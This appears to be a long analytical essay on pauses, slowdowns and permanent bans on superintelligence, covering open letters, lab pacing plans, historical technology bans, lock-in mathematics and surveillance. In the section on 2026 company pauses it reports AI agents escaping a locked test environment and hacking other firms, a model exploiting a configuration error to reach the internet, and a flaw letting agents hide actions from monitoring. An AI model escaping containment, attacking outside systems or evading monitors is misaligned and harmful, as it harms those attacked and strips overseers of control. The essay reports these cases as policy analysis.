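On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on laboratories to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. It asked companies to use the time to agree on shared safety rules, and governments to step in if the companies refused. Other AI research and existing products could continue, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). No leading laboratory announced a pause in response. More than 30,000 people had signed the letter by the time the six months ran out, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

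Few people wanted exactly what the letter asked for. In *Pause For Thought*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander described a debate on pausing AI held that September, in which nobody would defend a simple six-month halt. He called the letter a watered-down compromise that people had signed to show support for other positions. Some debaters preferred to wait until AI was about to become dangerous and then pause for as long as the West's lead allowed, which would be slightly less than two years if China were two years behind. Others wanted a pause until governments had set up a regulator.

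*A Narrow Path* (2024) proposes a much longer pause. It begins with measures to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Governments would then build international institutions that could survive rivalry between states, and scientists would work out how to build transformative AI that stays under human control. The 20 years are therefore meant as preparation for building powerful AI.

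The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), which more than 71,000 people have signed, sets no time limit. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described the statement as a call for a ban until the technology is safe. But Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

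Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with no end date, though they favour building superintelligence eventually. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes that governments first build an "off switch", the ability to halt dangerous AI work quickly. A short pause would then give them time to arrange a stable, long-term moratorium. Biologists and doctors could keep using narrow AI. The moratorium would last until people understood AI well enough to be confident of solving the safety problems. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the treaty, a speaker compared this with a plan in which American companies race ahead of China and then use their lead for safety work. He thought that plan might allow only a couple of months to solve everything.

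By 2026 the most prominent proposals were to slow AI development. In July, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors published a plan to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Later that month, AI company employees published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", requesting tools to slow development if that ever becomes necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The letter gives no duration or condition for resuming because its signatories were not yet calling for a slowdown.

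*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, on thezvi, includes the letter's full text and comments from signatories, who hoped for quite different things. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". A colleague who posts as viemccoy promised to fight "to ensure we don't pause forever". About 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's signed, by a count that took employee numbers from LinkedIn. Many of the rest may never have seen the letter, so these figures are weak evidence of how many employees disagree with it.

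Soares thought the letter too mild. He said that some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2 to 20 per cent and others put it above 90 per cent, and that engineers who disagreed like this about whether a bridge would collapse would close it immediately. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* defends the more modest aim of "building the brakes", so that people could slow down if they got stronger evidence of danger. It accepts that delay has downsides for people alive today, but argues that those who rule out restraint have no plan for a world in which survival requires it.

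Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace in September. He thought that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Under the pacing described in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well. Studying AI's dangers with the models of that period, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

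| Proposal | Date | How long | What would have to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month letter | March 2023 | At least six months | Nothing beyond the passage of time, though signatories wanted shared safety rules |
| *A Narrow Path* | 2024 | 20 years | Stable institutions, then a science of controllable AI |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | 2025 | No limit | Enough understanding to solve the safety problems |
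| Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025 | No limit | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Kokotajlo and co-authors' plan | July 2026 | About a decade of slower development | No halt to lift |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | July 2026 | None given | No halt to lift |
| Amodei's pacing plan | September 2026 | An extra year or two | Outside evaluators confirm that companies have made their models safe |

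On the total view, even the 20-year plan would lose almost nothing, because 20 years is two parts in 100 million of a billion-year future. The loss to people alive today would be much larger. At the present rate, about 1.2 billion people would die in those 20 years, compared with roughly 120 million in Amodei's two years.

The open-ended proposals are harder to assess because a conditional prohibition continues until someone decides its conditions have been met, whereas a six-month pause ends automatically. The statement does not specify how large a scientific consensus must be or how to measure public support. Either condition could go unmet for a very long time, even if most signatories expected superintelligence to arrive one day.

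### People who would never build it

A few people argue that superintelligence should never be built. Stop AI, a protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area, demands a permanent ban, arguing that nobody could prove that a machine smarter than people would stay safe forever. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued in his 2024 book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* that there is no evidence that people can control superintelligence and that controlling it is probably impossible. If he is right, the scientific consensus that the statement's signatories are waiting for will either never form or be mistaken, and their prohibition should be permanent.

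How sure someone needs to be that superintelligence can't be made safe depends on their view of value. In Bostrom's simplest person-affecting model, launching is better than never launching if the chance of success is above about 3 per cent. On the total view, a one-in-a-trillion chance would be enough. Waiting would usually be better than launching now or never launching, so on the total view the impossibility argument supports a permanent ban only if people are practically certain that no amount of further research would help.

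Other opponents, including three signatories of the statement whom Hardin quotes, say that humanity doesn't need superintelligence. The actor Stephen Fry sees "simply no need" for it and expects that people could neither understand nor control it. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, calls creating it immoral and "completely unnecessary". The historian Yuval Noah Harari also thinks it unnecessary, and fears that it would break the system civilisation runs on. All three would rather have AI tools that people can control.

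This is close to Aguirre's case for tool AI, which also judges a future by what people want today. By that standard, people would lose almost nothing by forgoing superintelligence, and even a small risk from the transition is enough reason never to build it. None of the three says outright that nobody should ever build it. They signed the same text as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who spoke of what scientists must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence".

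### What the polling shows

The Future of Life Institute released a national US poll with the statement. According to Hardin, 64 per cent of respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent supported robust regulation, and 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. Hardin gives no separate share for people who want superintelligence never to be built, so the 64 per cent may include them as well as people who would welcome superintelligence next year if it were safe.

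Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure appears to count everyone except the 5 per cent who supported unregulated development, so it would include people who had no opinion and people who wanted companies to move quickly under some rules. The poll is reasonable evidence that Americans want caution, but it comes from a group that campaigns for the prohibition, and it doesn't measure how many people would give up superintelligence for good. To find that out, a pollster would have to offer "never" beside answers such as "once scientists agree it is safe", and explain what people might lose with each choice. Someone who says "never" because superintelligence could take people's jobs might answer differently if told it could also cure their cancer.

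### The pauses companies made in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 18 August, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had stopped some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and restarted its largest planned run on 28 August.

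OpenAI soon paused again, suspending training of its most capable models in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the weaknesses they found, and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

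OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume training, and outsiders had limited means of checking. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a separate review earlier in the year by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. The reviewers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. In October, OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

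On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay did not follow an accident. Pre-training is the long, expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he wanted the time to improve security and align the model more closely with human values, and that he would extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough. Smaller research runs continue. The delay was still in force in early December.

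Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model to improve future ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found this so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. On what he calls the optimistic assumption that dangerous self-improvement is six model generations away, the waiting periods would total 84 days. He had already compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. He now thought 85 km/h was a more accurate figure than 50.

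| Company | What it stopped | How long | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | Lifted |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Lifted on 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks | In force until January or later |

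Even six weeks is less than a quarter of the pause proposed in the 2023 letter. These pauses show that a leading company can stop its most valuable work for a while, which many people had doubted. They are weak evidence about whether a halt lasting years could become permanent, because each company expected to resume soon and had strong commercial reasons to do so.

### Permanence as a fear

Most people who write about never building superintelligence are warning against it. Bostrom fears a "permafrost" and Barnett fears an indefinite pause, but neither says that his opponents generally want these outcomes. Alexander found that most people in the 2023 debate expected any pause to be temporary, because cheaper computers and better training methods would make it increasingly hard to enforce. This only partly reassured him, because he thought few people a century ago would have believed California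 could stop building houses.

Alexander would worry about a permanent pause because, although he put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 per cent, he thought that without AI there was a chance of more than 50 per cent that, within a century, people would be dead or sliding into social collapse. He expected engineered diseases to be the likeliest cause of death, followed by some mixture of stagnation, tyranny and falling birth rates. These are rough guesses, and comparing them means counting a badly run society as nearly as bad as extinction. Even on these figures, a short pause doesn't look dangerous. If the 50 per cent were spread evenly over the century, a ten-year pause would be worthwhile as long as it cut the risk from AI from 20 per cent to below about 16 per cent, and a two-year pause would have to cut it only to below about 19 per cent. Alexander expects the other dangers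 to take generations to reach crisis level, so the required cuts would be even smaller.

The leaders of the AI companies reject a full stop. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. If Anthropic ever stopped believing that, he writes, it would stop building. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Such a pause would remove the worry about authoritarian states but not the other two reasons. Those are reasons against never building AI, but they have much less force against a long delay. The blogger also sees no explanation of how Amodei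 would find out that he was wrong about safety.

Altman has proposed a ceiling instead of a halt. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, he called for limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. He said these limits "can increase over time" as safety measures and human abilities improve, but gave no schedule for raising them (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). If governments adopted a low ceiling and never raised it, humanity would have some superintelligence but forgo the far greater minds that many people think the best futures require.

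## Whether a ban could last forever

Altman's ceiling, like the open-ended prohibitions that campaigners want, would permanently diminish humanity's future only if nobody ever lifted it. Very few people are asking for a permanent ban. If one ever comes about, it will probably begin as a temporary measure that people never get round to ending.

### How a temporary halt hardens

In his 2023 essay, Barnett described three routes to an indefinite ban. Governments might write one into law, as many have done with human cloning. They might announce a short halt and keep extending it. Or they might leave AI development legal but regulate it so heavily that nobody could afford to continue. He defined an indefinite ban as legal restrictions that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years and have no fixed end date, and he put the chance of one at between 10 and 50 per cent. He thought a ban that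 lasted forever was possible but not particularly plausible. His range is a personal judgement, and no major government has imposed such restrictions in the three years since.

He expected governments to extend a halt by default. Nobody knows how to prove that an AI system isn't hiding its intentions, so a rule that demanded proof might go unmet for decades or centuries. Waiting would also make resuming more frightening. If the price of computing power halves every two and a half years, the same budget will buy 256 times as much after a 20-year pause, and the first developers to restart could make a sudden leap. Governments that foresaw the leap might prolong the halt, which would make the leap bigger.

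Bostrom adds two ways in which people might postpone superintelligence indefinitely without ever deciding to give it up. The first is procrastination. A swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps hesitating gives far more weight to the next minute than to the minutes after it. A government that reached its planned launch date might likewise postpone the launch, and do so again at every later date. The second can happen even if no one is inconsistent. The people in charge are rarely very old or very sick, so it may suit them to wait for decades. By then, other healthy people will have replaced them and will have their own reasons to wait.

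His formula for the best launch date gives a rough idea of how long this second kind of delay might last. In the earlier worked example, the best wait for the average person was 9.4 years. Officials whose yearly chance of dying is 0.1 per cent, roughly that of a healthy 30-year-old, would wait about 50 years, until the risk of a launch fell below 0.3 per cent. If such people were always in charge, the delay would be about five times as long, but it would still end unless safety research stalled before the risk got that low.

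Bostrom thinks competition would probably keep superintelligence from being postponed forever, unless one dominant actor or an international body controls the timing. If a leading company slows down, its pause ends when a rival catches up. A national moratorium can last longer, and he thinks it is more likely to become permanent if it grows out of a political movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials adopt it for technical reasons. He thinks a tightly enforced global ban, though more effective, carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because no country would be left to continue development and bring the ban to an end.

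### What happened to earlier bans

Earlier halts to research and technology lasted from a few months to several decades.

| What stopped | Start | How long | Why it held or ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms | July 1974 | About seven months | The biologists who called the halt agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California |
| All nuclear tests by the US, Britain and the Soviet Union | Late 1958 | Nearly three years | The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 |
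| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | 1963 | Still in force | Signatories could test underground, and fallout made cheating easy to detect |
| US funding of gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous, on flu, SARS and MERS | October 2014 | Three years | Officials introduced a review process, but a presidential order suspended funding for dangerous work again in May 2025 |
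| Cloning human babies | 1997 onwards | Still in force in many countries | The procedure would be dangerous, many people find it repugnant, and few want it |
| German nuclear power | March 2011 | Three months planned, now permanent | Parliament voted to close every reactor, and the last three shut in April 2023 |
| New US nuclear reactors | After 1978 | 45 years | Regulation raised costs, and no reactor begun after 1978 came into use until 2023 |

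The halt to DNA experiments was short because the scientists who called for it wanted to do the research and had planned a meeting to decide how. The longer halts lasted because people opposed the activity more strongly or had an alternative. For example, generals could test their bombs underground, and electricity companies could burn coal and gas.

Germany, Barnett's example of a short halt that became permanent, had already legislated in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government postponed the closures in late 2010, months before the Fukushima accident in Japan led her to suspend that decision for three months. The moratorium therefore returned Germany to a policy that millions of voters already wanted. This supports Bostrom's view that a halt is more likely to become permanent when a popular movement backs it. The nuclear test ban is also a less clear case of a temporary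 halt becoming permanent than Barnett suggests. The 1958 moratorium collapsed, the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history in October 1961, and the powers signed a narrower treaty two years later.

American nuclear power is the best example of a technology regulated to a standstill. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected reactors to supply 55.8 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000, but their share has been about 20 per cent since the late 1980s. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, safety oversight has made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. Regulators are blamed when something they approve goes wrong and get little credit when it goes well, so they have strong reasons to refuse. Companies that build few plants also don't learn to build them cheaply, which keeps demand low. Even this standstill may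 be ending, since President Trump ordered faster licensing in May 2025 and set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of advanced AI, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases in which someone could expect large gains from a technology but held back because of harm that would fall mainly on other people. The group has investigated three in detail: nuclear power, geoengineering (which could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere), and human challenge trials (which deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine). AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and that reluctance to run challenge trials led to between 100,000 and a million additional deaths during the covid pandemic.

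These sums are very large to leave untouched for decades, but the group admits it is unclear who could have collected them. Most of the gains from a cooler planet or an earlier vaccine would have gone to the public rather than to whoever paid for the work. AI companies expect to keep much more of the gains from their work, so the temptation to break a ban would be stronger. Restraint can also end abruptly. Climate scientists largely avoided research on geoengineering until 2006, when the editor of a major journal broke the taboo, and the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years.

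Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, has assembled a much longer list. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he notes that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered, and that nobody built Edward Teller's proposed bomb, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas later counted about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need proper study. He suspects that historians undercount restraint because abandoned technologies leave few traces and people later assume they would never have worked.

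Maas's list is good evidence that restraint is possible, but weaker evidence that it can be permanent. His longest deliberate case, the Tokugawa shoguns' control of firearms in Japan, lasted about 250 years. Historians dispute how strict it was, and it did not survive the arrival of foreign warships in the 1850s. Maas also warns that several features that helped restraint in the past are weak or missing in AI. Developers of the abandoned technologies often faced long, uncertain development with nothing to sell along the way, or a single institution owned the whole project. Neither is true of AI, which many competing companies already sell.

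### Whether every ban must end

Barnett compares a ban on AI to the effort to abolish tax havens. Most governments would gain if every country taxed capital properly, but each can attract money by taxing it less, so tax havens persist. He expects the gain from breaking an AI ban to be much larger. A country that did so might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade, and only a world government, or something close to one, could stop it.

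Falling costs would make the ban harder to keep every year. If an international agreement made computer chips eleven times as expensive and prices then halved every two to three years, as they have historically, chips would be back to their old price in seven to ten years. Algorithms also improve. In computer vision, researchers estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every nine months. Barnett suggested in 2023 that training an AI as capable as a human might eventually take only about $1 million of computing at that year's prices, which a small company could afford.

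Bostrom has also proposed the technological completion conjecture, which seems to rule out permanent bans. The encyclopedia entry *Technological completion conjecture* states it as the hypothesis that people will eventually obtain every capability the laws of physics allow, as long as scientific and technological development continues. There are many routes to most inventions, and a civilisation that keeps improving its chips, mathematics and neuroscience will keep finding new routes to superintelligence. If the conjecture is true, a ban on superintelligence alone would only delay it.

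However, the conjecture is a reasonable guess only about what happens if people keep looking, not about whether they will. A regime that stopped all research, or monitored it closely enough to stop every line leading towards superintelligence, would not contradict it. The word "eventually" also sets no time limit. Maas notes that people wove cloth for some five thousand years before the flying shuttle, a simple device that greatly speeds up a loom, appeared in 1733.

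In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a reply to Barnett and others, Jeffrey Heninger argues that ordinary institutions can hold back one technology for a long time. America built few nuclear reactors between 1978 and 2023 because it regulated the industry, though someone in 1978 might have thought such a slowdown would take a war or a police state. He also thinks the threat from rival states is smaller than it looks. Inventing a technology is much harder than copying one, and it depends on a few places with skilled people, capital and the rule of law. When regulation crushes one of those places, the work usually does not move abroad. He also expects progress in algorithms to slow, because money and talent would go to other industries.

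Heninger's examples make a ban of several decades look plausible, but he acknowledges that nearly all his evidence comes from pauses of about 50 years and that there is much less for a pause of 1,000. He thinks that to last that long, an institution must above all persuade each new generation that it is worth keeping. Even a police state has this problem, because it can't survive if its own elite stops believing in it. A thousand years is about 40 generations. If each had a 95 per cent chance of persuading the next, about 13 per cent of bans would last 1,000 years, and practically none would last 10,000.

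### How long an ordinary ban would last

A ban might end because someone cheats, the government changes or people change their minds. If the chance of this is a constant 1 per cent each year, the chance that the ban is still in force after *t* years is 0.99^*t*. About half of such bans would have ended after 69 years, and about 4 in 100,000 would last 1,000 years. On the total view, the average ban would reduce the value of the future very little.

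| Yearly chance of ending | Half gone after | Still in force after 1,000 years | Average share of a billion-year future lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 years | Practically none | One part in 10⁸ |
| 1% | 69 years | 4 in 100,000 | One part in 10⁷ |
| 0.1% | 690 years | 37% | One part in 10⁶ |
| 0.01% | 6,900 years | 90% | One part in 10⁵ |
| 1 in 10 million | 6.9 million years | Nearly all | About 1% |

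A ban would take away as much as 1 per cent of humanity's future only if its chance of ending in any year were about one in ten million, far lower than anyone has reason to expect of a human institution.

But some bans might have no chance of ending. Suppose one ban in a thousand becomes locked in, and the other 999 each have a 1 per cent chance of ending every year. The expected loss from lock-in is then about 0.1 per cent of the future, ten thousand times the expected loss from the bans that end. Lock-in accounts for most of the expected loss unless its probability is below about one in ten million. A person who accepts the total view and is 99.99 per cent sure that a ban would end should still worry almost entirely about the 0.01 per cent chance that it would not.

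A ban that makes AI safer can still be worth a small risk of permanence. Lock-in also matters less on a person-affecting view. If a ban had a 1 per cent chance of ending each year, and the death rate were 2.5 per cent a year, only about 29 per cent of people now alive would live to see it end, so a small chance of lock-in hardly changes what people now alive can expect.

A ban could also turn out to be permanent because civilisation ended while it was in force. If the background risk of that were 0.1 per cent a year and the ban had a 1 per cent yearly chance of ending, civilisation would end first in about one case in eleven.

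We can't learn from history how likely lock-in is. A ban with a 1 per cent chance of ending each year has a 61 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, so lasting that long is only weak evidence of lock-in. Someone who initially thought that one ban in a thousand was locked in, and that the rest had this 1 per cent yearly chance of ending, should raise their estimate only to about one in 600 after a ban has lasted 50 years. After 1,000 years, they should be about 96 per cent sure that it is locked in.

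The yearly chance that a ban ends could also change over time. Cheaper computing would raise it, while people getting used to the ban might lower it. Barnett imagines that, over centuries under a stable regime, people might come to see a lack of technological change as natural and even desirable. In that case, a ban would be most likely to end in its first few decades, and one that survived them might last much longer than its early record suggested.

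### Why permanence may require AGI

Past institutions have all faced some chance of ending, because founders die, successors interpret the rules differently, and rivals can overthrow the institution. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it technologically possible for institutions to avoid these causes of change.

Their argument begins with keeping a goal intact. Written constitutions lose their meaning because nobody can ask the people who wrote them what they meant. With AGI, the founders could preserve a mind that understood their intentions, store many digital copies, and use error correction to repair any damaged ones. Later officials could consult it about cases the founders never imagined.

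The institution would also need staff to carry out the goal. AGI systems could do this work because they would not grow old, and their operators could compare each one with the stored original and replace it if its values had drifted. If most of the world's economic and military powers gave the institution enough strength to defend itself, no rival could overthrow it. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could competently pursue any of a wide variety of goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The goal could be to prevent anyone from ever building superintelligence.

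A ban meant to last forever probably needs AGI to enforce it. A ban that also covered AGI would forbid the technology most likely to make it permanent, but if AGI were allowed, the world would contain many systems that can do AI research as well as people, and somebody would always be close to building superintelligence. The ban's supporters would also have to trust AGI with power that nobody could take back. Building an AGI that kept the same goal for a million years would require solving much of the problem that made superintelligence too dangerous to build.

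Someone could consistently want a permanent ban on superintelligence, enforced by an AGI guard, because a system of human-level ability with one narrow job might be much easier to control than a mind far beyond any human's. Yampolskiy, who doubts that people can ever control superintelligence, might still regard such a guard as the lesser danger. But a mistake in the guard's goals would last as long as the ban did.

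The argument also weakens the claim that a permanent ban would be a catastrophe. Without AGI, a ban would probably end some day, and on the total view even a very long pause loses little. A ban could be permanent if humanity had AGI, but AGI could then run laboratories and build spacecraft, so humanity could keep much more of its potential than it would with neither AGI nor superintelligence. The loss would be nearly total only if the institution enforcing the ban also forbade things like space settlement or the copying of human minds.

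Finnveden and colleagues don't show that lock-in is impossible without AGI. Bostrom's 2013 example of a regime that controls its people through surveillance and drugs doesn't need AGI, and narrow AI systems could search messages for signs of forbidden research. It is hard to believe that people could run such a regime for ten million years without a successful revolt, defection or loss of interest. Yet on the total view, a one-in-a-thousand chance that they could would still outweigh the loss from all the bans that end.

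### One AI that blocks the rest

In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, Max Tegmark imagined the extreme case, a "gatekeeper" superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent anyone from building another superintelligence while interfering as little as necessary. People under it might have helpful robots slightly less intelligent than humans and improve their bodies with machines, but they could never go further.

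A world with a gatekeeper has built a superintelligence, but it could still lose almost everything that superintelligence was supposed to make possible. This loss would be hard to classify in Bostrom's 2013 scheme. If people could never obtain the technologies that the gatekeeper blocked, they would be stuck on a plateau. If the gatekeeper's abilities count as humanity's, the world is technologically mature, and its failure to use those abilities is a flawed realization.

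In a 2012 paper, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a milder version called the AI nanny. It would be somewhat, but not vastly, more intelligent than people, and it would use worldwide surveillance to stop anyone from developing dangerous technologies. It would also work to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, which would remove most of what people alive today would lose from the delay. Unlike the gatekeeper, it would have to hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel wanted to give people time to understand superintelligence before they built it.

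A 200-year delay would lose only about one part in five million of a billion-year future. The greater danger is that the nanny would never hand over power, either because its design was flawed or because it never judged any successor safe enough. Goertzel's deadline leaves the nanny less room to postpone than a rule to wait until superintelligence was safe, but the deadline would work only if the nanny still obeyed it after two centuries as the most powerful system on Earth.

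## What enforcing an indefinite ban would take

Goertzel's AI nanny would enforce its ban by watching the whole world. In his 2023 essay, Barnett argued that human governments would probably need similar surveillance to hold back AI for more than a few decades, though he was unsure of this. He thought a pause would eventually fail without a global police state, but he did not think that people who call for a pause want one.

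### From data centres to home computers

Developers now train the most capable models on many thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which governments can find and inspect. Barnett expected this to change as training got cheaper. He used the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over the first 30 years of life, or about 10⁹ seconds, that adds up to about 10²⁴ operations. If a machine could learn as efficiently, the same amount of computing could train an AI of human ability, and Barnett based his 2023 figure of about $1 million on this. The brain weighs 1.4 kilograms and runs on 12 watts, so he thought the finished system might fit on a consumer device.

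Governments would then have to control ordinary computers as well as data centres. They would also have to control ideas, because better algorithms often come from small experiments and from papers that anyone can read. Barnett thought this would take worldwide monitoring and a police force that could suppress what people normally regard as free speech. Forcing in countries that refused to join might take a war. He expected the damage to outlast the ban, citing East Germans, who decades after reunification are still more likely than West Germans to vote for socialist politicians.

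Raw computing has not become much cheaper since he wrote. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that the computing for the final training run of its V3 model cost about $5.6 million. R1, the reasoning model it built on V3, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations in all, so 10²⁴ operations cost roughly $1.5 million.

But developers need less and less computing to reach a given level of ability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) relies on a 2024 estimate that the amount falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that took $1 million of computing to train in late 2023 would take about $40,000 worth three years later. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, reported training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 for about $73. The original cost about $43,000 in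 2019, so the price had fallen at a similar rate, about 2.5-fold a year.

Running a finished model has also become cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that scored about as well on standard tests as the world's best models had six to twelve months earlier.

Barnett's figure of 10²⁴ operations is a guess about where the trend will end. The trend has continued since 2023, but none of this confirms his figure. DeepSeek used four times as many operations and did not produce an AI of human ability.

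### The vulnerable world

Bostrom had made a more general version of the argument in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. He thinks humanity has been lucky so far not to draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If anyone could have built a nuclear weapon from sand and a microwave oven, he argues, a few murderous people would have been enough to destroy cities everywhere.

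He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments have little capacity to stop individuals before they act, countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

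To show what leaving this condition might involve, Bostrom describes a world in which everyone must wear a "freedom tag" around the neck at all times. The tag has cameras and microphones, and computers interpret the recordings as they arrive. If they detect something suspicious, an officer at a "patriot monitoring station" watches the feed and can question the wearer, or send a drone or the police.

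He says that a general defence against inventions that let individuals kill hundreds of millions would require constant worldwide surveillance, and that in some cases the surveillance would have to be in place before the invention appeared. He considers this a reason for surveillance and stronger global governance, and thinks that the more probable the hypothesis is, the stronger the reason. He also discusses the dangers of both, including tyranny, and does not conclude that governments should build such a system, all things considered, though many readers have taken him to be proposing one.

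He also does not recommend halting technology, and calls general relinquishment "exceedingly unpromising". In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković compares this remark to a driver's despair over a broken car with thousands of parts. A mechanic can fix the car because he knows roughly how the parts fit together. Ćirković wants researchers to map possible technologies in the same way, so that they can find the dangerous ones before anyone builds them. Such a map would help a government ban one technology and leave the rest alone, but anyone who wanted to build the dangerous one could read it too.

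The hypothesis supports Barnett's conclusion only once superintelligence is cheap to build. As long as it requires a vast data centre, no one can build it alone, and governments can enforce a ban by monitoring companies and one another. Freedom tags become relevant only once someone could build it at home.

### Tyranny without neighbours

The economist Bryan Caplan warned in "The Totalitarian Threat", a 2008 book chapter, that a world government might lead to permanent tyranny. He observed that popular revolt has rarely ended totalitarian rule. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, while the Soviet Union and Maoist China changed because new leaders lost faith in the system, partly after seeing that freer countries were richer. A world government would face no foreign armies, and its leaders would see no richer neighbours. Better surveillance would make dissent harder, and longer lives for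 the rulers would make successions rarer.

Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He raised this to 25 per cent if a world government of any kind appears, and lowered it to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall. These are guesses, but the gap between them shows how much he expected rival states to reduce the risk. He thought an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

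If he is right, people should be most suspicious of world government when somebody offers it as protection against another catastrophe. His argument is weaker against a ban that several independent powers enforce on one another, since their citizens can still see people living differently under rival powers.

Surveillance might also create some of the people it is meant to catch. Ćirković argues that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a physicist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A fictional character is poor evidence of how common such people are, but the effect would matter greatly if one person with a home computer could break the ban.

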